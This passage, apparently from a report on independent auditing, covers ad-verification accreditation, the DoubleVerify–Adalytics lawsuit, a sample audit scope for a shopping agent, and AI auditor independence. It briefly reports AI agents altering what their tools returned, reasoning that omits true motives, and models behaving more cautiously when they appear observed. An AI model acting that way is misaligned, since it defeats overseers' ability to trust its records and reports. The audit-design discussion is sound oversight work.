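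METR's numbers are more reliable than its finding about motive. An investigator can count the agents that posted on a message board, but to infer their motives she has to rely largely on what they wrote, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behaviour. Zhukov's emails were better evidence of intent, partly because they matched what he did with the money. Some of the agents' records were also unreliable because agents had altered what their tools returned.

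METR could examine only the records it was given. In Uber's case, a judge could punish Phunware for destroying its logs, and in Zhukov's, the FBI could search his files. A private evaluator has neither power, so if an AI company withholds a file, the evaluator may never learn that the file existed.

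## What accreditation of an auditor covers

An auditor who cannot search a company's files may still get to read them if the company agrees in advance. Ad verification firms let outside auditors read their files in return for accreditation, a formal finding by an outside body that an auditor's methods meet a published standard. The bank from the savings-account campaign might choose a verification firm because the firm displays the double checkmark of the Media Rating Council (MRC). The mark helps the bank only if the MRC's auditors examined the product the bank is buying.

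### From a written standard to a vote

The Media Rating Council (MRC) first writes a standard. For invalid traffic, volunteers from media companies, agencies, advertisers and audit firms review each change. The main trade bodies for American advertisers and ad agencies then approve it, and the public can comment before the MRC adopts it. The MRC's *Audit and Accreditation Process* requires a firm that wants accreditation to supply complete information, meet the MRC's minimum standards, undergo an audit every year and pay for it.

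Independent accountants do the auditing. According to the Media Rating Council's April 2025 statement, they inspect code, test the firm's internal controls, analyse its data and run planned test activity through its live systems. They check, for example, whether the firm removes the bots on the industry's list from the figures it reports to clients. These auditors can see the firm's own data and results, whereas Adalytics had to infer a firm's verdicts from what a crawler had logged.

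They have no such list for sophisticated invalid traffic, and the Media Rating Council (MRC) does not expect a firm to catch all of it. The firm has to assess the risk in each category, such as infected devices or false domain names, and develop methods to deal with it. The auditors then test whether those methods work. The MRC mentioned no minimum share of bots that a firm must catch, so two accredited firms could differ a good deal in how many they miss.

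The accountants' report is only advice. The board of the Media Rating Council (MRC) makes the final decision, under a position it took in *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008). Every MRC member has a seat on the board. The MRC's *Benefits of Membership* lists broadcasters, cable networks, print and internet companies, advertisers and ad agencies among the members, and says they can join any audit committee in which they have a business interest. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* describes two rounds of voting, first by a subcommittee for the medium concerned and then by the whole board of about 170, with one vote per membership.

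These members want different results, because a publisher earns more when firms count fewer of its visits as invalid, while an advertiser saves money when they count more. If the bank joined, it could vote and read the audit reports. Otherwise it can read the firm's published description of its methods but not the report on how well they work, which is confidential to the members, the accountants and the firm.

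### One firm, several products

The MRC accredits particular measurements in particular settings, not whole companies. PPC Land's *Media Rating Council* describes an accreditation of Integral Ad Science (IAS) that covers impression counts, viewable impressions and invalid-traffic detection only for IAS's connection to Amazon's buying platform.

The dispute over Adalytics's bot study showed how easily a buyer could misunderstand what accreditation covers. The Media Rating Council's audits did not cover billing or the platforms' decisions to serve ads. The MRC also disclosed that IAS had no accreditation for pre-bid detection or for the publisher tool that had classified HTTP Archive's bot as valid. DoubleVerify's pre-bid detection was accredited, but its publisher tools were not.

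A client could therefore have asked whether IAS was accredited for invalid traffic, been truthfully told that it was, and bought a pre-bid filter that no MRC auditor had examined. IAS was due to submit that filter for audit during 2025. The filter passed in June 2026, according to the list of decisions that the Media Rating Council (2026) published in July.

| IAS service | April 2025 | June 2026 |
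|---|---|---|
| Detection of invalid traffic after delivery | Accredited | Accredited |
| Pre-bid avoidance of invalid traffic | Not accredited | Accredited on computers, mobile websites and mobile apps |
| Publisher tool that Adalytics examined | Not accredited | Not among the services listed |

The new accreditation for IAS's pre-bid service is narrower than the older one for its post-delivery measurement. Only the older accreditation's entry lists internet-connected televisions.

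Companies can add to the confusion by making true statements about their accreditation. After Adalytics criticised the video ads that Google placed on partner websites, Google replied that the MRC had "audited and accredited" its viewability measurement and its defences against invalid traffic, as Digiday reports. Ron Pinelli, who runs digital standards at the MRC, then said in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council on TrueView skippable* that, for video ads on partner sites, the accreditation covered only one ad format and only the numbers in one Google report. Google's separate accreditation for brand safety, which concerns the content next to an ad, excluded partner sites, YouTube's live streams and YouTube's children's service. Pinelli conceded that the MRC needed to be more explicit about what it excludes.

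Journalists can make the same mistake. MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report* told readers that filtering after delivery means advertisers do not pay for bot traffic, but the MRC document it summarises disclaims any insight into billing.

The Media Rating Council (MRC) has made public the letters that list the exact scope of every accredited service. Before that, each firm could choose whether to share its own. The letters show what the auditors examined, but not what weaknesses they found. In its July 2026 guidance on AI, the MRC suggests that buyers ask measurement firms what outside reviewers such as the MRC observed about their methods. A buyer who isn't an MRC member has to trust the firm's answer.

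### Ads on a site that hosted abuse images

In February 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the MRC what would cause a firm to lose its accreditation. They were responding to another Adalytics report, which had found big brands' ads on imgbb.com, an image-sharing site known to have hosted child sexual abuse material since at least 2021. Advertisers had used DoubleVerify and IAS products on those ads.

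The letter gave the MRC a week to answer (U.S. Senate, 2025). The senators asked how many firms had lost accreditation for breaking the rules, what the MRC did about firms that misdescribed their accreditation, and whether a firm could keep the fees it earned on an illegal site. They complained that accredited firms had used their status to "evade scrutiny".

The senators also cited the Media Rating Council's (MRC) 2018 rules on ad verification, under which a firm should check sites against lists of known illegal ones and should have a process for reporting to the authorities any others it finds. The senators treated these provisions as requirements. In its invalid-traffic standard, however, the MRC uses "must" and "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If the 2018 rules use the words the same way, an accredited firm could have ignored both provisions without breaking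 a rule.

DoubleVerify replied publicly that its customers had very few impressions on the site and that the "vast majority" of the ads appeared beside neutral content, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. It gave its pre-bid controls much of the credit. The advertisers who worked with Adalytics could not have checked this because, as MediaPost notes, their suppliers did not give them each page's address. Integral Ad Science (IAS) wrote in *IAS unwavering commitment to foster a safe digital advertising ecosystem* that it had responded to the senators. The MRC does not appear to have published a reply.

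As in the bot study, a verification firm's tag on one of these ads does not prove that the firm failed, because the client may have paid it only to count impressions. The senators had a stronger case when they asked what the accreditation covered. The Media Rating Council (MRC) uses "ad verification" to mean checks on where an ad appeared, and it describes DoubleVerify's accreditation for this as "property level", meaning a whole site or app. A check at that level isn't much help on an image-sharing site, where one page may hold a holiday photo and another evidence of a crime. IAS's main entry in the same list carries the note "excluding Ad verification", although the senators had described both firms as accredited for it. The MRC gives no reason for the exclusion.

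### TAG's seal and its fraud rates

Digiday reports that the senators asked the same questions of the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies companies throughout the ad supply chain. BriefGlance's *Ad Industry's Watchdog Certifies 196 Firms Amid Rising Digital Threats* (2026) reports that TAG awarded 307 seals to 196 companies this year, and that 74% of the seals followed an independent audit.

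TAG also publishes fraud rates, which the MRC does not. TAG calls a supply chain a certified channel when three or more of its companies, such as the agency, the buying platform and the selling platform, are TAG-certified. TAG's *US Ad Industry Extends Success in Fight Against Fraud* reports that invalid traffic in these channels stayed below 1% in the United States for the fourth year in a row. In Europe, the rate had been below 1% for six years, according to TAG (2024).

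These numbers come from verification firms' own verdicts. TAG (2025) used data from four MRC-accredited firms, including DoubleVerify and IAS, for its report on European savings. For an early study, five advertising groups submitted data on 75 billion impressions, according to AdExchanger's *TAG Claims That A Clean Supply Chain Reduces Fraud By 84%*. The totals exclude bots that the detectors missed. The MRC believes that a "material amount" goes undetected. If that amount is at least 5% of activity, the MRC's usual threshold, and certified channels are typical, undetected bots would outnumber the ones TAG counted by more than five to one.

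TAG's estimates of how much certification helps vary widely, mostly because it has compared certified channels with different things.

| Study | Comparison group | Invalid traffic in that group | Reduction in certified channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early US study | A "blended" overall rate | 11.41% | 88% |
| US, 2023 | Channels with one certified company | 1.19% | About a third |
| Europe, 2024 | Non-certified channels | Not given | 62% |

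The first row comes from MediaPost's *Tag Fraud Benchmark Study*. The second follows from a TAG press release reposted by jotup.co (2023), in which the rate with one certified company was 46% higher than in certified channels. The 2025 European report again uses a high comparison rate, 10.36%, for channels without any anti-fraud protection. A comparison with those channels mostly measures the value of filtering bots, which a company can do without certification. Companies that apply for certification may also have already been more careful.

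According to the 2023 release, the industry has agreed on a rate below 1% as the benchmark for effective anti-fraud work. A company can get below 1% by blocking more bots or by hiring a verification firm that detects fewer of them.

### Six parts of an agent that an audit could cover

If a provider advertised its AI agent as "independently audited", a user would face the same problem as IAS's clients, because the audit could have covered any of six things.

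| What the auditor examines | A question about the washing-machine purchase | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the language model respect a €600 limit in test tasks? | Instructions and tools that the provider adds |
| Agent product | Does the app buy a machine that meets the request? | Other versions, and later updates |
| Tools | Does the shopping search find every suitable machine? | What the agent does with the search results |
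| Commercial arrangements | Which shops pay commission, and do they get better placement? | Favouritism that nobody paid for |
| Conduct in use | What did the agent do in a sample of real purchases? | Rare failures, and steps that nobody logged |
| Billing | Do fees and commissions match the contracts? | Whether the purchase was any good |

The model is probably the easiest part of an agent to audit, because an auditor can test it without a shop, a payment card or customers. But testing it reveals the least about steering, because a model could pass every test and then receive search results that list the shops that pay commission first.

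Even an audit of the finished product may cover only how it treats certain people. In August 2026, the non-profit AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI lab. An auditor working in the provider's office, on an employee's account, might therefore see a slightly more careful agent than an ordinary user does.

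### A scope statement for the washing-machine agent

A useful scope statement would specify which of the six parts the auditor examined, how, and what was left out. The following example uses an invented provider and invented figures.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Service | The provider's shopping agent, version 4.2, in its phone apps and on its website, for users in Ireland |
| Tasks | Purchases of household appliances that cost between €100 and €1,500 |
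| Dates | We tested from 1 February to 30 April 2027. This statement expires after a year, or earlier if the provider changes the model, its instructions or its commissions |
| Permissions | We placed 600 orders from 150 long-standing customer accounts, which we did not identify to the provider, and checked each order against the user's limits |
| Steering | We ran 2,100 purchases with commissions switched on and 2,100 with them off, in a copy of the provider's system |
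| Conduct in use | We compared the agent's logs with the shops' orders for 1,000 randomly chosen purchases |
| Billing | We compared fees and commissions with the contracts for the same 1,000 purchases |
| Our own accuracy | Our reviewers missed 4 of 80 violations that a colleague had planted among the logs |
| Access refused | The provider withheld its contracts with two shops, which account for 9% of purchases |
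| Not covered | Groceries, travel and subscriptions; the agent inside other companies' apps; the model in other products; the provider's later use of personal data |
| Payment | The provider paid for this audit |

This lets a reader work out how strong the results could be. If all 600 orders stayed within the users' limits, the auditor could be 95% confident that the agent oversteps those limits on less than 0.5% of orders. The steering test has a margin of about 3 percentage points, so it could miss the effect of a commission that changed 2% of purchases. If the two shops with secret contracts pay the most, the 9% could matter more than its size suggests.

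The expiry rule is stricter than the MRC's yearly cycle because an update can suddenly change how an agent shops. But a provider that adjusted its agent's instructions every week would never have a valid statement, so the auditor would probably have to allow small changes and repeat a shorter set of tests after each one.

### Six AI companies must hire auditors by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies had promised outside audits in September, but that accord set no dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

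Little is known about what the auditors will do. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will "monitor model safety" alongside an internal team. The companies must also announce a plan for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That description applies much more to the break-in at Hugging Face than to a €59 warranty. It covers the model and perhaps some of its conduct in use, but doesn't mention commissions or bills. If one of these companies later calls its shopping agent audited, a user should ask whether the audit covered how the agent shops.

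The companies have pledged to hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor may therefore start work before there is a standard to check against, whereas the MRC wrote its standard before sending in the accountants. Each company also has its own standards. Stan adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

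Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may do the auditing, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but readers can check her point against the accord.

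### Standards for people who audit AI

Several organisations are trying to fill this gap, but not all of them aim to audit the same thing. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That earlier standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A provider could therefore hold a valid certificate without anyone having observed its agent make a purchase.

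AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. With a scale like this, readers could learn how thorough an audit was, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone. They would still need a scope statement, because an auditor can thoroughly examine the wrong part of a system.

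Accountants are starting to test agents too. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute whose standards also govern the MRC's audits, recently announced a joint service with AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. According to Desai, the service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly testing is more frequent than the MRC's annual audits, but still slow for a product that may change every week.

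The Media Rating Council's planned AI standards come closest to covering agents that act for a buyer. The council lists buying agents operated by a seller among the risks the standards are meant to address. An advertiser who used one would be in much the same position as a shopper whose agent earns commission from the shop.

The largest developers may eventually have a single body, and it too would examine the model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, citing the body that regulates American stockbrokers as his example.

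None of these efforts has settled what an auditor needs to see. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor can be no better off with a million documents than with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants the audit team to have the same roles as the development team. By that rule, an audit of the washing-machine agent would need somebody who knows how affiliate contracts work, and a team of AI safety researchers might well not have one.

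Auditors also need to be able to publish their findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish. Anthropic could still remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks this exception defeats the plan. A company probably could not let auditors publish everything, since a description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But a list of commissions is also proprietary, and it is the main evidence in an audit for steering. A scope statement could at least list the subjects the company had removed.

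### The case for accrediting auditors anyway

The MRC has shown that it can act against a powerful company. In 2021, networks complained that Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, had counted too few viewers during the pandemic. The MRC confirmed the undercount, according to Next TV's *Media Rating Council Says Comscore Local and National TV Services Being Audited*. Nielsen had asked the MRC to pause the accreditation of its national service, but the MRC suspended it, along with the accreditation of local services, S&P Global reports. Some of the members behind that decision had lost money because of the undercount, so they had evidence of the problem and a reason to act on it.

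A company can also withdraw from the audit process. The Media Rating Council's list for the second quarter of 2026 includes two television measurement products, Nielsen One and VideoAmp, whose owners withdrew them before the audits were complete. Nielsen also paused audits of its radio diaries for six months, and the diaries are unaccredited during the pause. The council publishes these decisions, so a buyer can at least ask the company for its reasons.

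IAS's pre-bid filter is a more modest success. Adalytics, a critic, published examples, and the Media Rating Council (MRC) answered that nobody had audited the product. Fourteen months later, the MRC's auditors had audited it. The audit was already planned, so Adalytics may not have caused it. The MRC credits such reports with helping it press for audits of more services, but it also said they had often made little real difference to its requirements.

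A shopping agent's auditor would need to see the provider's system and its contracts with shops, much as the MRC's accountants see a verification firm's code. Verification firms give the accountants this access because, as Barrett Media notes, many buyers and sellers consider the MRC's double checkmark a necessity for a serious measurement company. The agent's provider won't have that incentive until a company it depends on, such as a card network or an app store, refuses to deal with unaudited agents.

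## Who pays the auditor, and what happens to outside critics

If card networks refused to deal with unaudited AI agents, every provider would have to buy an audit, but most would choose and pay their own auditor. That would give the auditor a reason to please the company it examines. Any conflict is less obvious in advertising, where the advertiser usually pays the verification firm and wants to hear about bots, but these firms also have other customers and products. DoubleVerify had to describe its other customers and products in public filings until it stopped being a listed company in December 2026.

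### Seven cents for a thousand ads

DoubleVerify's *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $748 million and a total of 9.5 trillion ads measured. DoubleVerify divides the revenue into three parts.

| Service | Revenue in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activation: helps advertisers judge ad space before they buy it | $427.3 million | 57% |
| Measurement: checks ads that advertisers buy directly from publishers, social platforms and streaming services | $249.7 million | 33% |
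| Supply-side: works for the platforms and publishers that sell ad space | $71.3 million | 10% |

Advertisers pay for the first two, mostly by volume. The $677 million they pay works out to about 7 cents per thousand ads, so the bank would pay roughly $700 to have ten million savings-account ads checked.

DoubleVerify charges the same fee whether it calls an impression valid or invalid, so it gets no direct reward for missing a bot. It could still lose money by finding too many. If it told the bank that a fifth of its traffic was invalid, and the bank moved a fifth of its budget to billboards, DoubleVerify would lose a fifth of its fee. But if it never found any bots, the bank would have little reason to pay it.

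Activation creates a slightly stronger conflict, because DoubleVerify earns most of this revenue on ads that the advertiser buys. If its filter rejects a bot and the bank buys nothing instead, DoubleVerify earns nothing. Normally the bank would spend the money on the next suitable visitor, but the conflict matters when good ad space is so scarce that a strict filter would leave part of the budget unspent.

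Clients could punish a firm that let bots through to protect its fees. DoubleVerify has more than 2,500 customers, and none provides over 10% of its revenue, so it can also give one of them bad news without risking much of its income. In 2025 it kept 99% of its 75 largest customers. They may have stayed because they were satisfied or because they couldn't tell a good detector from a bad one.

DoubleVerify has been growing by measuring more ads. Its volume rose 11% in the third quarter of 2026, while its average fee fell 2% (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). A competitor, FouAnalytics, offers unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year, which would pay for measuring about 28 billion ads at DoubleVerify's average rate. A flat fee removes the reward for measuring more ads, but it gives the firm a reason to spend as little as possible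 on each one.

### Working for both sides

DoubleVerify also works for publishers, which prefer a lenient detector, and it markets its supply-side services to them as a way to maximise their revenue. These services grew 25% in 2025, compared with 14% for the whole company.

Advertisers still pay DoubleVerify more than nine times as much as sellers do, so favouring publishers would be a large risk if advertisers found out. Contracts with sellers also include guaranteed minimum payments, so part of that revenue doesn't depend on how much traffic passes. Accreditation offers less protection, because the Media Rating Council's accreditation of DoubleVerify did not cover its publisher tools at the time of the bot dispute.

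DoubleVerify may depend more on the buying platforms than on the publishers. Two buying platforms collected 24% and 12% of its 2025 revenue, about $270 million together, from advertisers who used its products there. Buying platforms keep a share of these payments and tell DoubleVerify how much advertisers used its products. They also have considerable control over how the products work on their systems, and some offer rival products cheaply or free.

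DoubleVerify therefore has a reason to keep quiet when a buying platform ignores a correct warning about a bot. But its reply to Adalytics's bot study did attribute some of the examples to the platforms.

### Choosing the ads and grading them

DoubleVerify also sells software that helps choose ads. In 2023 it bought Scibids, whose AI decides how to bid for ad space, and in 2025 it launched AdVantage, which combines Scibids with DoubleVerify's quality checks. It also bought Rockerbox, which estimates how much advertising contributes to sales. The bank could now pay one company to pick its ads, check them and report whether they worked.

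If AdVantage picked bad ads for the bank, the bank would have to find out from DoubleVerify's own measurements. DoubleVerify says AdVantage cut the cost of good-quality ads by 20 to 30%, presumably by its own definition of quality. A bank that wanted independent evidence could use AdVantage only in randomly chosen regions and compare its own counts of new savings accounts there and elsewhere, much as eBay did to test its search ads.

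Other industries restrict this combination of services. Two American laws limit what else auditors and credit-rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of DoubleVerify's interests changed a verdict. Known-answer tests have shown that verification firms miss bots, but this doesn't establish bias, because honest firms miss bots too. To demonstrate bias, a researcher would have to show that the errors depend on who is paying.

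Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. A tester could make a similar comparison for an ad verification firm by sending the same bots to pages where a publisher had hired the firm and to pages where an advertiser had.

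### New owners, and no more public accounts

Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, agreed to buy DoubleVerify in a deal worth about $2.15 billion, according to Law360's *3 Firms Advise On $2.15B Nielsen, DoubleVerify Deal*. *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (afaqs!, 2026) reported on 3 December that the purchase was complete. DoubleVerify keeps its name and will operate independently of Nielsen's other businesses.

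Nielsen's purchase of DoubleVerify creates another possible conflict. Nielsen's audience figures help set the price of American television advertising, and DoubleVerify looks for fraud on streaming television. If DoubleVerify found that many viewers of a streaming service were bots, the finding could embarrass Nielsen. There is no evidence that this has happened. Before the sale, DoubleVerify also had an influential owner, the investment firm Providence, which had two executives on its ten-member board.

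Integral Ad Science (IAS) has also been sold, for $1.7 billion, to affiliates of the investment firm Novacap. Law360's *Vista Equity Hit With Stockholder Suit Over $1.7B IAS Sale* reports that a former shareholder is suing over the sale, alleging that a controlling shareholder wanted it in order to escape claims of insider trading. The allegation doesn't concern the accuracy of IAS's work.

Advertisers lose some information through these sales. Rijo notes that DoubleVerify will stop publishing its accounts, so in a few years nobody outside the company may know whether two platforms still collect 36% of its revenue. The Media Rating Council could fix this by requiring the firms it accredits to disclose how much they earn from buyers, from sellers and through each large platform.

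### Adalytics has something to sell too

Adalytics competes for clients with firms it writes about, and in February 2025 it said on its website that it publishes research on problems in advertising partly to "attract new clientele". A study that found nothing wrong would attract few clients, so Adalytics has a reason to look for faults and pick striking examples.

The bot study has at least one weakness that is consistent with this financial interest. It quoted DoubleVerify's praise for its own pre-bid filter but didn't mention that the firm also removes bots from the count after delivery. The omission may be innocent, since the study was about pre-bid filtering. As with DoubleVerify, any bias is inferred from who earns money and how.

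Adalytics published its examples, which helps readers because DoubleVerify could contest them individually. An advertiser can't do that with a verification firm's report that 2% of its impressions were invalid.

Advertisers would have few critics left if they ignored all those with a commercial interest. Ben Edelman's employer and Cloudflare also sell protection against the kinds of misconduct they exposed.

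### DoubleVerify v. Adalytics

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025 for false advertising, defamation and three related wrongs. It alleged that the bot study had hurt its share price, prompted worried calls from customers and taken up staff time. On 27 April 2026 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, let all but one of the claims proceed.

MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that the judge dismissed the claim of interference with business relations because DoubleVerify had not identified a specific relationship that the study affected. The company may revise and refile that claim. At this stage the judge had to treat DoubleVerify's allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Adalytics had done anything wrong.

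The false-advertising claim depends on whether a research report can count as an advertisement. Chuang remarked that Adalytics's report "reads more like an analysis of other products" than like sales material. He let the claim go ahead because DoubleVerify alleged that Adalytics competes with it and publishes such reports to attract business. To win, DoubleVerify will have to produce evidence of that motive.

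DoubleVerify's defamation claim is mostly about what readers would infer from the study, which is that its services don't work and that its customers pay for bots as a result. For the most part, it does not allege that the study's statements were literally false, and it concedes in its complaint that its pre-bid filter lets through about 1% of the simpler kind of invalid traffic. Maryland law allows a defamation claim based on inference but requires "an especially rigorous showing", as the legal blogger Tushnet explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. The wording itself must suggest that the author intended or endorsed the inference.

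Chuang gave weight to Adalytics's statement that log files and invoices suggested advertisers were billed for impressions served to declared bots. That passage didn't name DoubleVerify, but he thought a reader could fairly take it to include the company.

He also had doubts about DoubleVerify's case. The company argued that Adalytics had blamed its pre-bid filter for ads whose buyers might never have turned the filter on. But the company didn't allege that any substantial number of its customers advertise without the filter.

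To show that Adalytics knew its implications were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, DoubleVerify pointed out that it had published a pre-emptive article two months before the study, and that Adalytics had sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Chuang considered these allegations sufficient but not "overly compelling".

The case was apparently still unresolved in early December 2026, with no news reports of a trial, a settlement or a later ruling.

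### What an outside auditor can learn from the ruling

Adalytics's general disclaimers did not protect it at this stage because, as Chuang noted, they never addressed the implication in dispute. Adalytics would probably have been safer if it had written next to each example that it didn't know whether the advertiser ultimately paid for the ad. Chuang also refused to treat the study as protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal.

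Suppose a tester reports that a shopping agent added a €59 warranty to 12 of 100 orders. If the provider automatically cancels these warranties the next day, her report is true, but readers will wrongly conclude that 12 people lost €59. Once she has finished testing, she should ask the provider about the warranties and publish its answer.

A university or charity that sells no competing product would be harder to sue for false advertising, but it could still be sued for defamation. Even a successful defence costs money, and a company with annual revenue of $748 million can keep a lawsuit going for years, which may bankrupt a small research firm. The ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts, but it could discourage accurate as well as misleading criticism.

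A company also needs some remedy when a critic misleads its customers. The lawsuit might uncover the records the bot study lacked, because each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other.

### Pollution auditors who could not be fired

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. By the late 2000s a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

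Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
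- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system to see how honest its auditors were. For dust from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just inside the limit, at 75 to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

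The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported violations in 15.5% of readings, while rechecks found them in 44.3%, so auditors reported about 35% of the true rate. Under the new system, they reported violations in 33.1% of readings, while rechecks found them in 38.5%, which raised the share to 86%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a better choice of firms does not fully explain the improvement.

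Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at other plants. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. A few extremely high readings at the other plants account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

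The regulator's enforcement probably explains this pattern, since plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded it by less than half.

### Would the Gujarat system work for AI agents?

The trial doesn't show that payment from a central pool is enough, because the researchers introduced it together with the other changes. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. Reported pollution jumped when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that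 this change had its own effect, but they had not randomised its timing.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than an agent's conduct. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar results, and the median recheck took place ten days after the audit. An agent may have changed by then, so a second team would need access to the version that was first audited. That team could recheck spending limits and bills quite easily from saved records. But two honest auditors testing for steering could reach different answers by chance unless both had large samples.

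Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms, and each plant took about three days of measurement a year. Few people can audit an AI agent, and they need longer to learn how a provider's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields should stay with a client for more than a year. Longer terms save effort but give the auditor and client more time to become friendly. The trial was too short to show whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually collude with the auditors.

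Advertisers could run a similar trial fairly cheaply. A group could pool money, let an outsider assign verification firms to their campaigns at random, and have a tester send known bots to a fifth of them. The firms with the most accurate verdicts would earn more.

### Three kinds of independence

An auditor of AI agents can lack independence even if nobody pays it to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

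| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the agent | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Changes by the agent, but not by its provider |
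| 2 | An outside firm that the provider hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Changes after an outside witness has registered the record |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, and it gets its data by a separate route | Invention of the record in the first place |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose the washing-machine agent's provider hires an outside firm, which uses another company's model and tools but reads the provider's ordinary logs. The firm scores 2, 2 and 1, so the audit gets a 1. A regulator's auditor that ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of its work would get a 0.

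Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule by arguing that a dishonest provider needs only one weak point. If the provider can rewrite the logs, the auditor's independence from it won't help. They also cap the second score at 1 when a provider won't disclose which model it uses, since the auditor might be using the same one.

The grade does not show how much an auditor examined, because an unaltered record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company whose tool cut off 74 web pages at exactly its size limit. They therefore want auditors to state the scope of each important record separately.

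### Ten auditors with the same blind spot

A provider might use several AI auditors to compensate for a weak one. But AI models can make the same mistakes, so ten of them may be much less useful than ten independent auditors.

Suppose each auditor misses a fault with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the average result of n auditors has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so it becomes steadily more reliable as n grows. If the mistakes of any two auditors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n auditors are then only as reliable as a smaller number of independent ones:

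effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten auditors and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred auditors would give about 1.98, and adding more would never raise the result above two.

Real correlations may be near 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Those judges were rating text, not auditing agents, so the figure may not apply to agent audits.

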